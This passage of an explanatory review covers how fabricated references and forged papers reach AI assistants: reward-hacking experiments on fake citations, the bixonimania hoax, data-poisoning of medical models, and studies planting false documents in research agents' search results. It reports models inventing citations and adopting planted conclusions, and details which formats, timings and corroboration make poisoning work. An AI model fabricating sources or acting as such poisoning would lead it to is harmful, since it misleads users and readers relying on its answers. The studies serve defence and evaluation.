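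The excess method is limited because it assumes that nothing else made titles harder to find after 2022, and it can't identify which individual references are fake. Still, the proportion of papers with at least one such reference rose by 2 to 23 percentage points across the four collections, and the low end is close to Nature's 1.6%. The Lancet figure is best read as a count of cases that a strict test could identify, and it almost certainly far underestimates the total. Nature's number is probably too low as well, since the journalists checked only 100 publications and the software had flagged a few hundred more as carrying some risk.

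### Why language models write references that look right

References follow a strict pattern, and a model's training data contains millions of them. The model learns which surnames go with which topics, what titles in a field sound like, and how a journal's DOIs begin. Most papers appear only rarely in the training text, so it has far fewer chances to learn which authors and page numbers belong with a particular title. Because the model continues text with likely words, it fills in a reference with likely details. Naddaf and Quill examine an AI-written reference to a nonexistent 2022 review of single-session therapy. The listed first author does study the subject, the co-authors have published with that person, the volume number is plausible for the year, and the DOI starts like others from the same journal.

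This explains how a model can invent a reference, but not why it does so instead of admitting it doesn't know one. One proposed explanation is that training rewards answers that look well supported. The people or programs that rate answers during training will often prefer one with sources, and if nobody looks the sources up, invented ones raise the rating as much as real ones. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested this idea with preregistered experiments.

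Naboulsi put 900 questions about law and the sciences, including medicine, to 12 versions of openly available models built on Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2. Three were base models, trained only to continue text, and nine had gone through some or all of the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Under a neutral prompt, an estimated 34% of the assistants' answers contained a fabricated reference. When the prompt asked for at least two citations, the figure rose to 74%, or to 57% before a correction for errors in the checking. It was 45% when the prompt asked for an equally long answer without mentioning sources, so length explains only part of the rise. Another part comes from the number of references, since an answer with more of them has more chances to include a fake one.

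Three base models fabricated less when asked for citations, but mainly because they stopped citing. A fourth, from the Qwen2.5 family, cited freely, and its fabrication rate rose from 48% to 72%.

Naboulsi's more specific prediction failed. If the models had learned to fabricate because fabrication was rewarded, later training should have increased it most on questions with obscure sources, where the incentive to fabricate is strongest. Fabrication rose from 5% to 57% on those questions, but it rose about as steeply on questions with well-known sources. Most of the increase came in the first stage of assistant training, when a model imitates example answers and is not yet rewarded for its own. The models may therefore have learned to cite by imitating the examples, without any reward for fakes.

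In another test, Naboulsi built a simple scorer that used only surface features, such as the number of references and their format. The assistant's answer scored higher than the base model's 86% of the time, but only 52% of the time when both had the same number of references, so the scores depended mostly on that number. A company that rated answers this way would push its model toward more references, real or not, but the experiment doesn't show that any company did. Naboulsi's verdict on whether reward explains the faked citations is "possibly, but not proven", because a model that was just following the user's request for sources would also supply them, even if it had no real ones.

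These models have at most 72 billion parameters and answered without web search, so the percentages don't apply to current commercial assistants. Search should help, because a model can copy a reference it has found instead of recalling one. But Zhao and colleagues found that the rate was still rising in August 2025, when search was already a common feature.

### Fraud or carelessness

Guillaume Cabanac, one of the researchers who exposed sneaked references, learned from a Google Scholar alert that a dental journal had cited him. The reference garbled the title of one of his preprints, named Nature as the journal and gave a DOI that didn't lead to the preprint. One of the dental paper's authors told Naddaf and Quill that ChatGPT had suggested the reference and that it had slipped in during drafting. The journal corrected the reference in March 2026. The error looks like carelessness, and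 the author had nothing obvious to gain from it.

Other cases look more organized. Topaz and colleagues describe 11 papers from 2025 in a single surgical journal, all with the same two core authors, that contained 15 fabricated references on topics ranging from gene-editing diagnostics to gut bacteria. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), they consider this pattern consistent with a paper mill. The references alone can't show whether a mill was involved, because two hurried authors using a chatbot might produce the same pattern. Fraud and carelessness can also occur together, since a mill that writes fraudulent papers with AI can be careless about their references.

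Across the literature as a whole, the evidence points mostly to AI use by ordinary authors. Zhao and colleagues found the growth in fake references concentrated in papers where only a small share of the references was fake, which we would not expect if a few fraudsters were inventing whole papers. Papers whose wording suggested AI help had more fabricated references, and so did the arXiv subfields with more such papers (a correlation of 0.44). But these are associations, and Topaz and colleagues note that growing paper mill activity and changes in which journals are indexed may have contributed to the rise that began in mid-2024. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, compare the two audits and stress that neither establishes where any individual reference came from. An audit can show that a title doesn't exist, but drafts, chat logs or a confession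 would be needed to identify who or what invented it.

Journals stop some of these references. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political economy journal, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of them, and Grounded AI's software flags roughly ten times as many problems in submissions as in published work. But when Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions, 85% of the nonexistent references were still there. The 85% figure covers only manuscripts that journals accepted, so it is consistent with journals rejecting many others. Editors seem to be better at rejecting suspicious manuscripts than at removing nonexistent references from the ones they accept.

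A fabricated reference can start to look real once it is in print. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a fast-growing number of these entries that match no actual publication. Someone who searches for the title to check that the work exists may find an entry with citations.

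## How does a forged paper reach an assistant's answers?

Bixonimania is an eye condition that Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented in early 2024 to see whether chatbots would pass it on as medical advice. It supposedly discolours the eyelids after too much exposure to blue light from screens. She planted it in blog posts and then in two fake preprints, and chatbots from Microsoft, Google, Perplexity and OpenAI described it as real. Chris Stokel-Walker (2026) reported the experiment in Nature, in *Scientists invented a fake disease. AI told people it was real*. Few forged papers can be linked so clearly to AI assistants' answers, but the dates show that the preprints can't have caused the first ones.

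### The bixonimania experiment

Osmanovic Thunström wanted to show her students where the training text of language models comes from. In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she explains that much of it comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of web pages. She gave her fake lead author a university affiliation because she expected models to rank universities highly as sources, and she put the disease's name in blogs because crawlers collect those too. According to ThePrint's *Researchers published fake studies on a made-up disease. AI fell for it* (2026), she also consulted an ethics adviser and chose a low-risk condition.

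She left plenty of signs that it was a hoax. "Mania" is a psychiatric term that no eye doctor would use for a skin condition. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, roughly means "lying loser", and his university doesn't exist. The first preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), reports a detection accuracy of 92% and adds that "this entire paper is made up". It also thanks a professor at Starfleet Academy for her help and her lab aboard the USS Enterprise. The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a trial on "fifty made-up individuals" funded by the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation. Other signs take some knowledge to spot. Both preprints define blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is roughly green to red, and the second reports skin types Q and Z on a scale that runs from I to VI.

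The table combines dates from Nature's reporting with the records of the preprint server and the journal.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 March 2024 | Two blog posts on Medium describe bixonimania |
| 13 April 2024 | Copilot and Gemini describe it as a real condition |
| 15 April 2024 | The preprint server receives the first preprint |
| 26 April 2024 | The first preprint goes online |
| 27 April 2024 | Perplexity gives its prevalence as one in 90,000 |
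| 6 May 2024 | The second preprint goes online |
| 27 November 2024 | A paper in the journal *Cureus* cites the second preprint |
| March 2026 | Chatbots still give contradictory answers |
| 30 March 2026 | *Cureus* retracts the paper |
| 7 April 2026 | Nature publishes its article |
| 10 April 2026 | The server withdraws the preprints |

Copilot called the fake disease "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" two days before the server received the first fake study. Only the blog posts were public by then, so the format of a scientific paper can't explain Copilot's answer, or Gemini's from the same day. Some news reports get this order wrong. Tangermann, in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*, writes that chatbots began to treat the disease as real within weeks of the upload of the fake studies.

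Chatbots might have treated "bixonimania" as real even without the blog posts, because a question about the disease implies that it exists. Copilot's remark would fit any unfamiliar disease name. Gemini's answer that excessive blue light causes the condition is more specific, but the question may have supplied that detail. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, some of the questions named the disease, while others asked about eyelid colour due to blue light.

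Osmanovic Thunström could have added a control by asking the chatbots the same questions about a second invented disease that nobody had posted anything about. If the chatbots had described that one too, the blog posts would have made no difference. To measure the effect of the paper format, she would also have needed one disease that appeared only in blogs and another that appeared only in preprints. Her experiment was a demonstration and included none of these conditions, but other researchers have since run controlled tests of paper-like formatting.

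The best evidence that the planted text reached the chatbot comes from conversations in which Osmanovic Thunström didn't name the disease. When she described pink eyelids, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other ordinary causes. It suggested bixonimania only after ruling those out and hearing about long hours at a screen. A model is very unlikely to produce that word by chance, so text about the disease must have reached it. But the influence seems to have been modest, since the fake disease came last. Osmanovic Thunström gives no dates or model versions for these conversations.

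It is also unclear how many people received such an answer. AI Central's *Bixonimania* traces a widely shared figure to OpenAI's estimate of all the health questions people ask ChatGPT in a day, not just those about this disease.

### Retrieval or training?

Osmanovic Thunström set out to trace how text gets into training data, but if the planted text influenced the first answers, their timing suggests it did so through retrieval. Developers usually fix a model's training text months before release, so a blog post from mid-March could hardly have been in the training data of a model that people were using in mid-April. A search engine, however, can pick up a new page within hours.

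Perplexity, which builds its answers from web searches, is the clearest example. Heilig's *BIXONIMANIA & CO* dates Perplexity's answer about prevalence to 27 April. The answer gave a figure of one in 90,000, which also appears in the abstract of the forged preprint posted the day before. Unless the blog posts contained the same number, the answer almost certainly came from the preprint.

Retrieval may also explain why the jokes made so little difference. The explicit admissions that everything is made up are in the body of each preprint, not the abstract, which mostly reads like ordinary medical research. A search tool that gives the model only the abstract or a few extracts can leave them out. We don't know what text the chatbots received. If it included an admission, the models need better judgment. Otherwise, the search tool needs to fetch more of the document.

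By March 2026, the planted text had been online for two years, long enough to enter the training data of newer models, but the answers from that month don't show how it reached the assistants. ChatGPT described bixonimania to Nature as "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", and a few days later it treated the disease as real, according to Tangermann. La Nación's *Inventaron una enfermedad y lograron engañar a la IA* (2026) reports that Copilot described it as not yet a widely recognised diagnosis and Perplexity called it an emerging term. ThePrint adds that the same tool could accept or dismiss the disease depending on how the question was worded. This inconsistency could come from searches that return different pages, or from randomness in how models generate text.

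The companies' replies don't settle the matter either. A Google spokesperson said that Gemini's early answers came from a previous model, as NDTV's *Researchers Invented A Fake Eye Condition* reports, and that Gemini tells users to consult professionals about medical questions. OpenAI said that its technology had become "better at providing safe, accurate medical information". Perplexity told Nature that it doesn't claim to be 100% accurate, but does claim to be the AI company most focused on accuracy. A better model might be less likely to repeat false claims, but if it searches the same web, it will still find the same preprints. OpenAI's reply is also hard to reconcile with the change in ChatGPT's answers in March 2026.

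After Nature published its article, many chatbots began telling users that the disease was fictional. Kumar (2026), in *AI medical misinformation fooled every major chatbot*, assumes that the companies updated their databases. They may have, but the answers could have changed without an update, because any assistant that searched for the disease's name would now find Nature's article. Most forged papers never get an article in Nature, so a search for them will turn up only the forgery.

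### How search indexes take in papers

Scopus and PubMed choose which journals to cover, so the fake preprints would have had little chance of entering them directly. Google Scholar instead uses software to search the web for documents that look like scholarly work, with a title, authors, an abstract and a list of references. It finds theses and conference papers that the selective databases miss, but nobody judges whether each document should be included. Other databases import DOI records automatically, so a preprint can appear in several search tools once one server has posted it.

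Preprints.org, a server that belongs to the publisher MDPI, received *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* on 15 April and approved it ten days later, according to the server's record. Whatever its check involved, the server approved a paper that openly states it is made up. The server marks its preprints as not peer-reviewed, but this warning can get lost when another database copies only the title and abstract.

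In an early study, *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar*, Haider, Söderström and colleagues (2024) found that even obvious fakes could get into Google Scholar. They searched for two phrases that ChatGPT often produced at the time, including "as of my last knowledge update". They excluded papers that declared their use of AI or had a good reason to contain the phrases, which left 139 questionable papers. Of these, 89 were in journals outside the main citation databases, 19 were in journals that those databases cover, and the rest were student papers and working papers. More than half (57%) dealt with health, the environment or computing. Many had copies on several websites, so taking down one copy would not have removed the paper from search results.

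The study is now mainly of historical interest. It could detect only papers that still contained a chatbot's stock phrases, so it doesn't show how many AI-written papers were in Google Scholar. Using AI doesn't make a paper's findings false. But Google Scholar listed these papers even though they were the easiest to catch.

### Poisoned training data

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, published in Nature Medicine, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained their own models on The Pile, a large public collection of text that developers have used to build language models. They replaced a small part of it with medical misinformation written by AI and compared the results with models trained on the original text. They kept the poisoned models to themselves and planted nothing online. The bixonimania experiment had no such comparison, so we can't learn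 much about training from it.

In the first test, misinformation about 30 medical concepts made up 0.5% or 1% of the training text. Clinicians who didn't know which model had written a passage found more harmful statements in the output of the poisoned models. Those models also produced more harmful statements about concepts the planted articles had not targeted.

The team then focused on vaccines and used much less misinformation. It replaced one million of the 100 billion training tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads) for a 4-billion-parameter model, or 0.001%, with misinformation. This took about 2,000 articles, which cost five dollars to generate. The model then produced 4.8% more harmful content. The poisoned models did as well as the clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those tests would not have noticed the problem.

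The researchers estimate that a similar attack on Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. The estimate assumes that the attack's success depends on the share of bad text in the training data rather than the number of bad documents. A developer's filters might remove many of the articles, and the models in the experiment were tiny by current standards.

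Osmanovic Thunström planted only four documents. On a subject like vaccines, four documents would almost certainly be lost among the millions of genuine ones. But nobody else had written about bixonimania, so in 2024 a model could learn about it only from her documents and whatever repeated them. It may therefore take far fewer documents to teach a model about an invented subject than to teach it a false claim about a familiar one, though models often fail to retain facts they have seen only a few times. The Nature Medicine study doesn't test this. It also doesn't test credibility signals, since it didn't compare articles that looked like journal papers with articles that didn't.

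Alber and colleagues also built a defence that checks a model's answers, so it doesn't depend on finding the bad documents. It extracts medical claims from an answer and looks them up in a database of established relationships between diseases, drugs and symptoms. The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages, with roughly one false alarm for every four correct ones. It should work well against an invented disease, which would have no entry. The drawback is that a genuine discovery would also have no entry until somebody added it.

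### From an assistant's answer to a published citation

The *Cureus* paper reports an ordinary study of dark circles around the eyes, or periorbital melanosis (POM). In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) examined 250 patients at a hospital in Mullana, India. Those with mild dark circles averaged 3.1 hours of screen time, and those with severe ones averaged 6.6. In discussing the effects of screens, the paper describes bixonimania as "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and cites the second preprint.

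*Cureus* retracted the paper 16 months later, after *Nature* contacted the journal. The retraction notice mentions "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease". The sentence about bixonimania was a small part of the paper, and the figures on screen time did not depend on it.

Osmanovic Thunström suspects that researchers are citing references that AI tools have suggested, without reading them. That would explain the citation, but nobody has shown that it happened here. The reference has the right title and authors and a link to the actual preprint, unlike the references that language models fabricate from memory. The page was probably found through a search, which an assistant with web access or a hurried author using Google Scholar could have run.

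If an assistant was involved, it found the fake and summarised it as a research finding, an author cited that finding in a paper, and the paper now turns up in later searches. The fake then has the support of real doctors and a real peer-reviewed journal. A second assistant, or a careful reader, may mistake the two papers for independent sources.

Suppose a mention in one paper triples the odds that a disease is real. Two independent mentions would multiply the odds by nine, but if the second paper only repeats the first one's claim, the odds should still only triple. To avoid treating the repetition as new evidence, an assistant has to follow the reference back to the preprint instead of counting the papers that agree.

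Osmanovic Thunström believes that the *Cureus* paper made models more likely to treat bixonimania as real. She doesn't offer a before-and-after comparison, but one answer from March 2026 hints at the paper's influence. It called the disease a "proposed subtype of periorbital melanosis", the term used in the *Cureus* paper, whereas both preprints use "hyperpigmentation". This is weak evidence, because AI Central also uses "periorbital melanosis" when describing the original blog posts, and the model may have taken the term from there.

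The loop can also start by accident, when an assistant repeats a fabricated reference from a published paper. The preprint server withdrew Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep's *Bixonimania*, and its notice gives "fabricated and non-authentic content" as the reason. An invented reference has no preprint to withdraw, so the only way to correct the record is to correct every paper that cites it.

Osmanovic Thunström guesses that other authors have tried to cite her preprints and that reviewers stopped them. Journals rarely publish the manuscripts they reject, so her guess is hard to check.

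## How far do academic-looking documents sway research agents?

The bixonimania experiment didn't compare formats, so it couldn't show whether looking like a paper helped the hoax. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) made that comparison. For each of 100 research questions, they planted a false answer among the sources that AI research agents could find. They varied the answer's format (paper, blog post, news article or social media post) and the institution that had apparently published it.

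### The effect of one planted document

The questions come from DeepResearch Bench, a set of test tasks for research agents. One is how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule is uncertain. The planted answer is that Gaussian 23, supposedly a 2024 release of a chemistry program, has a keyword that solves the problem. According to the planted documents, the keyword improves accuracy by at least 17.3%, a 2025 review in *Nature Catalysis* calls it the most reliable approach, and 92% of groups in the field have adopted it. Zhu's team made all of this up, and checked each of the 100 planted answers against primary sources, official records or peer-reviewed literature to be sure that none was accidentally true.

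The test framework, MisKnow-Agent, used the model DeepSeek-V4 Pro to write the documents. For each question, it invented five institutions at each of three levels of authority and wrote one document per institution in each of the four formats. That makes 60 documents per question and 6,000 in total, of which 5,933 passed the quality checks. The team kept the documents off the public web and inserted them into the search results of two open-source agents, ByteDance's DeerFlow and WebThinker. Each agent ran on three models: DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro.

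The study measures the *false-conclusion adoption rate*, the percentage of completed reports that endorse the planted conclusion as their own. A report that only mentions, quotes or refutes the conclusion doesn't count. DeepSeek-V4 Pro also judged the reports, and its verdicts matched human reviewers' on 99.7% of a sample of 300.

Without planted documents, the rate was 0% in all six combinations of agent and model. A single planted document raised the average to 54.7%. Adding more made little difference, with averages of 61.0% for three documents and 58.3% for five.

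These rates are high partly because the documents were easy to find. In the main comparison, the agents retrieved a planted document in 72% to 98% of tasks, depending on the combination. When they did, 51% to 81% of the reports adopted the false conclusion. The overall rate is the product of these two rates. For example, DeerFlow with Intern-S1-Pro retrieved a planted document in 94% of tasks and adopted the conclusion in 80.9% of those, which gives 76%.

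The study therefore can't show how often research agents repeat forgeries in practice, because nobody knows how often they come across one. If an agent came across a document like this in one of every 1,000 questions and adopted its conclusion 65% of the time, about one report in 1,500 would be wrong for this reason.

### Format and institution

The table shows the adoption rate for each type of document. Apart from the feature being compared, the documents were papers from high-authority institutions, with up to three available for each question. The last column shows the rates for Google's Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product that Zhu's team tested separately.

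| Type of document | Average of six open combinations | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Paper, high authority | 61.0% | 54% |
| Paper, medium authority | 57.7% | 46% |
| Paper, low authority | 46.2% | 8% |
| Blog post, high authority | 53.0% | 41% |
| News article, high authority | 44.0% | 34% |
| Social media post, high authority | 37.5% | 28% |

Papers had the highest rate and social media posts the lowest in all six open combinations. Zhu and colleagues conclude that looking like a paper is a stronger cue than the institution's authority, because the gap between papers and posts (23.5 percentage points) is larger than the gap between high and low authority (14.8 points).

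But the formats also differ in length. The instructions asked for 1,200 to 2,000 words for a paper, 700 to 1,100 for a blog post, 450 to 800 for a news article and 120 to 300 for a social media post. The adoption rates fall in the same order. A longer document has room for more figures and supporting arguments, and it makes up more of the text the agent reads. Some of the 23.5 points may come from length and detail instead of academic appearance, and only a test with short papers or long posts could separate these effects.

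The effect of the institution is easier to interpret because the instructions kept writing quality the same at every level and changed only the apparent publisher, including its name, web address and type of outlet. The 14.8 points are therefore mostly a response to a credibility signal that a forger can easily change. The signal's strength varies, and in two of the WebThinker combinations medium-authority sources did slightly better than high-authority ones.

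A search could have exposed many of these institutions. The framework specified names that were "realistic-sounding but synthetic", but the published examples include an "MIT Quantum Simulation Center" and an "ETH Zurich Institute for Theoretical Catalysis", which attach an invented centre to a famous university. An agent that looked up the centre, and not just the university, should find no record of it. The review in *Nature Catalysis* has the same weakness, because it is an invented article in a real journal. When an agent adopted the conclusion anyway, it had either skipped such checks or ignored the result. A paper-mill article with real authors in a real journal would pass these checks, so we can't tell from the study how agents would handle more careful forgeries.

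Gemini Deep Research responded to format much as the open agents did, but low authority reduced its rate far more, to 8%. The number of documents also mattered more: the rate was 27% with one document, 54% with three, and between 50% and 56% with four or five. The comparison with the open agents is imperfect because Zhu's team couldn't add documents to Gemini's search results, so it supplied them as local files and left web search on. An assistant may reasonably assume that a user wants it to rely on the files they provide. The Gemini results are therefore closer to a case where a user uploads a dubious paper than one where an agent finds it online.

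### When the agent reads the document

A document's timing mattered more than either its format or its publisher. The average adoption rate was 40.5% when Zhu's team put the planted documents in the results of the agent's first search, and 44.2% when the documents could turn up during later searches. When they appeared only in the last results before the agent wrote its report, the rate was 85.5%, and no combination was below 77%.

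An early document can lose its influence as the agent reads more. When the false documents came first, WebThinker, which splits a question into narrow parts and compresses what it has read, adopted their conclusion in 27.7% of reports, compared with 53.3% for DeerFlow. When they came last, the rates were 87.7% for WebThinker and 83.3% for DeerFlow. WebThinker seems to have lost track of some of the early documents, without being any better than DeerFlow at recognising them as false.

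A document's position in a list of results hardly mattered. The averages were 66.2% for documents at the top, 64.5% for those at the bottom and 65.5% for those in their natural positions. A forger whose page reaches the first ten results may therefore gain little from ranking higher, at least with these two agents.

### Why agents accept documents that the same models reject

Before the experiment, five models with web search (GLM-5, Kimi 2.6, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro) checked every document, and Zhu's team kept only those that all five judged misleading. Three of these models then powered the research agents, which endorsed the documents' conclusions in more than half of their reports.

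The difference in instructions explains much of this. The team told the checkers to decide whether a document's main claim was real, search for its specific figures, find out whether the institution published such work, and distrust the document's own web address. The research agents had to answer a question. A document that addresses the question directly and gives precise numbers looks useful for that, and nothing in the task prompts the agent to check whether the keyword exists.

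The checkers also had the advantage of searching the ordinary internet, which contained no support for the claims, while an agent that searched for confirmation could find another planted document.

The checkers' perfect record is also weak evidence of their accuracy, because the final set includes only documents that all five rejected. If any checker accepted a document, the framework rewrote it and tried again. The team also doesn't report how the checkers treated genuine documents. Their instructions allowed them to reject a claim if they found no support for it, so they could also reject a genuine recent discovery. The experiment shows that these models can reject such forgeries when asked to look for them, but not that they would make a reliable filter.

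### Two defences and their combination

Zhu and colleagues tried to bring this checking into the research itself. Their first defence adds a paragraph to the user's question, telling the agent to treat what it retrieves as unverified until a primary source or independent reliable sources support it, and to qualify or leave out any claim with weaker support. In their second defence, another agent running on the same model reviews the finished report. It picks out the claims that matter to the conclusion, searches for evidence on each, and corrects, qualifies or removes those the evidence doesn't support.

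The team tested two defences on DeerFlow, an added paragraph and a second agent. Without either, the adoption rate was 60% to 76%, depending on the model. The added paragraph reduced it to between 37% and 57%, and the second agent to between 20% and 58%. With both, the lowest rate was 15%, and the combination worked better than either defence alone for DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B.

For Intern-S1-Pro, combining the paragraph with the second agent worked no better than using either alone. The rate was 57% with the paragraph, 58% with the second agent and 62% with both, all below the original 76%. Zhu and colleagues note that the second agent searches the same results as the first, including the planted documents, so it can find the forgery again and take it as confirmation. This is a weakness of the design, but it applies equally to the two models for which the combination worked. The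 difference between 57% and 62% may also be due to chance, since it amounts to five reports out of 100. When the team compared DeerFlow and WebThinker on the same questions with DeepSeek-V4 Pro, a gap of the same size was well within what chance would produce.

### Text that looks clinical

The recognisable style of medical records may work as a credibility signal in the same way as a paper's layout. Mahmud Omar and ten colleagues tested this in a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. They gave language models three kinds of text: real hospital discharge notes to which doctors had added one false recommendation, 140 examples of health misinformation from social media, and 300 short clinical scenarios written for the study. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports that the study covered 20 models and more than 3.4 million queries, and other accounts of the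 paper agree. *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the announcement from the researchers' own institution, Mount Sinai, mentions only nine models and a million prompts.

The models accepted the false claim in 31.7% of 158,000 plain prompts, according to HCPLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI*. The rate was 46.1% for the discharge notes and 8.9% for social media. The plain prompt asked the models to identify incorrect or fabricated medical information, according to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, so asking them to look for errors was not enough to stop them from accepting false claims in this test. By contrast, Zhu's checkers, which also had web search, rejected every document in the final set.

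In Mount Sinai's announcement, Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, concludes that the wording of a claim influences these models more than its accuracy does. The comparison between 46.1% and 8.9% doesn't quite support that, because the claims were different. The social media examples included well-known myths, such as the benefits of rectal garlic, which may have been debunked many times in a model's training data. The false recommendations in the notes were more ordinary, such as advising patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. Each was also a single item in a long, otherwise genuine document. To isolate the effect of style, the researchers would have needed to put the same claim into both kinds of text.

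Adding a sentence to the prompt while leaving the claim unchanged gives a better-controlled result. When the prompt said that a senior clinician with extensive experience confirmed the statement, acceptance rose for the discharge notes and the invented scenarios, but there was no material difference for the social media posts. Telling the models that many people supported the claim reduced acceptance from 31.7% to 11.9%. The models also had to report any logical fallacies, which may have made them more likely to reject a claim backed by such an obvious appeal to popularity.

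GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims, while Gemma-3-4B accepted 63.6%. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters averaged more than 45%, and those with more than 30 billion were typically below 25%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current assistants, and better models may well have reduced the problem.

### Trusted sources against repetition

An assistant often has to choose between a false document and a true one. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) studied how 13 openly available models make this choice. The models came from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families and had 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model saw two tables about an invented person, building or other entity. The tables disagreed on one fact, such as a date of birth, and the model had to pick one version. Since the entities were fictional, the models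 couldn't know the answer from training.

The researchers measured how likely a model was to choose each version when neither table had a source, then added sources and measured the change. If a model has a 50% chance of choosing version A without sources and a 62% chance when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media user, its preference for the agency is 12 percentage points. They showed every pair in both orders because models tend to favour an answer because of its position.

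All 13 models in the study preferred a fact with a source to one without. Overall, they ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and individual people and social media accounts last. Eleven of the 13 preferred both agencies and newspapers to either kind of individual source. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. Academic titles had only a weak effect. The study supports Zhu's finding about institutions, but it didn't test academic ones such as journals or universities.

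Repetition reversed the ranking. When two different social media accounts gave the same version in separate tables, all the models chose it over the government's version, and their preferences shifted by an average of 33.9 points. The shift was almost as large (30.0 points) when the same account supplied both copies, even though there was no second source to justify it. When the researchers instead named both accounts above a single table, preferences shifted by only 6.2 points, and the models still chose the government's version. The models responded to repeated text and largely ignored how many sources were behind it.

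By contrast, extra documents had only a small effect on Zhu's open agents, probably because the planted claims had little direct competition. Hardly anyone publishes a page saying that a chemistry program lacks a certain keyword, so a single planted document may have been the only one to address the point. In Schuster's experiment, every claim had a direct rival, and repetition influenced which one prevailed.

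Telling the models to consider the sources' credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues then trained a copy of one small model, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same answers when a table appeared twice as the original gave when it appeared once. Together with a prompt about credibility, this cut the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 to 9.6 points, in contests between a table from a government agency and one with no source. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the agency. In contests between government and social media tables, the effect fell by 78.3%. The training had used only newspapers and individual people as sources, so the improvement carried over to other kinds of source.

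The method makes a model more consistent, but the model still relies on source labels, which a forger can fake. A forger no longer gains by posting the same claim many times, but can still gain by posting it once under a government agency's name. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting duplicates would have worked just as well in their simplified experiment. Real documents repeat one another in different words, and the team hasn't shown that the retrained model handles that.

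### Fabricated corroboration and citation cartels

Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, tested what happens when several web pages support one another's false claims. The study covers shopping rather than science. They invented 154 brands of sunscreen, power banks and other products and added 770 fake pages about them to a collection of 72,039 real ones. The fake pages came in three versions. The first only praised the brand, the second placed the praise in a plausible guide or review, and the third used different kinds of page to provide apparently independent support, such as ratings, test reports and user feedback. Each version used the same number of fake pages.

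Ten agents answered 120 questions with each version, and the test measured how often an agent that had seen a fake brand went on to recommend it, even weakly. The average rate was 43% for simple praise, 48% for the guides and reviews, and 51% for the pages that backed one another up. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 29.7% to 38.6% and then 51.6%. Corroboration didn't raise the rate for every model, though. GPT-5.6-sol went from 33.3% to 47.6% and then 46.8%, and Kimi-K3 hardly changed.

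The agents' ability to recognise the evidence as unreliable fell more. On a scale from 0 to 2, with GPT-5.5 as the judge, their average score dropped from 1.02 for simple praise to 0.33 for the corroborated pages. Bi and colleagues call this the "corroboration trap". They also found that too many signs of authority on one page could make the agents more suspicious, as early versions that repeated words such as "official" and "certified" often did.

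A prompt that urged caution helped some agents much more than others. With corroborated pages, Kimi-K3 recommended the fake brand in 18.8% of cases, down from 35.9% without the prompt, while GPT-5.6-sol only improved from 46.8% to 42.9%. Under the prompt, agents obtained new evidence from a genuine page in about 17% of cases for each of the three versions, up from 2%. They still recommended the fake brand more often with corroborated pages (38.6%) than with simple praise (28.6%), and less checking can't explain the difference. The agents may have been less willing to change their minds after checking, but only 23 of the cautious runs had accepted a fake brand and then found independent evidence, which is too few to be sure.

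Fabricated corroboration and citation cartels both make connected sources look independent. An impact factor doesn't show which citations were arranged, and an agent that reads a review, a ranking and a test report favouring the same sunscreen may not notice that one person wrote all three. Spreading bait over several sites can also defeat provenance tagging, a defence that Luo and colleagues propose.

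A citation cartel leaves references that Clarivate can count, but web pages can agree without linking to each other. Luo and colleagues describe the fake pages as citing one another, whereas Bi and colleagues define the third version by its matching claims and don't mention links. A check of who cites whom would miss pages that agree without linking, so an agent would need another way to detect their common origin.

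## What do citations and claimed credentials in a prompt change?

Users can add credibility signals to a prompt by citing a paper for a claim or mentioning their own job. To test the effect of citations, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, built AuthorityBench, a set of 220,564 prompts about general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Fabricated citations made all seven models they tested more likely to get *true* claims wrong, by 3 to 22 percentage points. Khurana and colleagues describe this as poor reasoning under pressure from authority, but in three of the models the results look more like a general shift towards disbelief.

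### One claim in four versions

AuthorityBench combines true and false claims with real and fabricated citations, which gives four conditions of about 55,000 prompts each. The table shows the format for one claim. Brandvold is a made-up author, while the paper by Jumper and colleagues is real.

| | Fabricated citation | Real citation |
|---|---|---|
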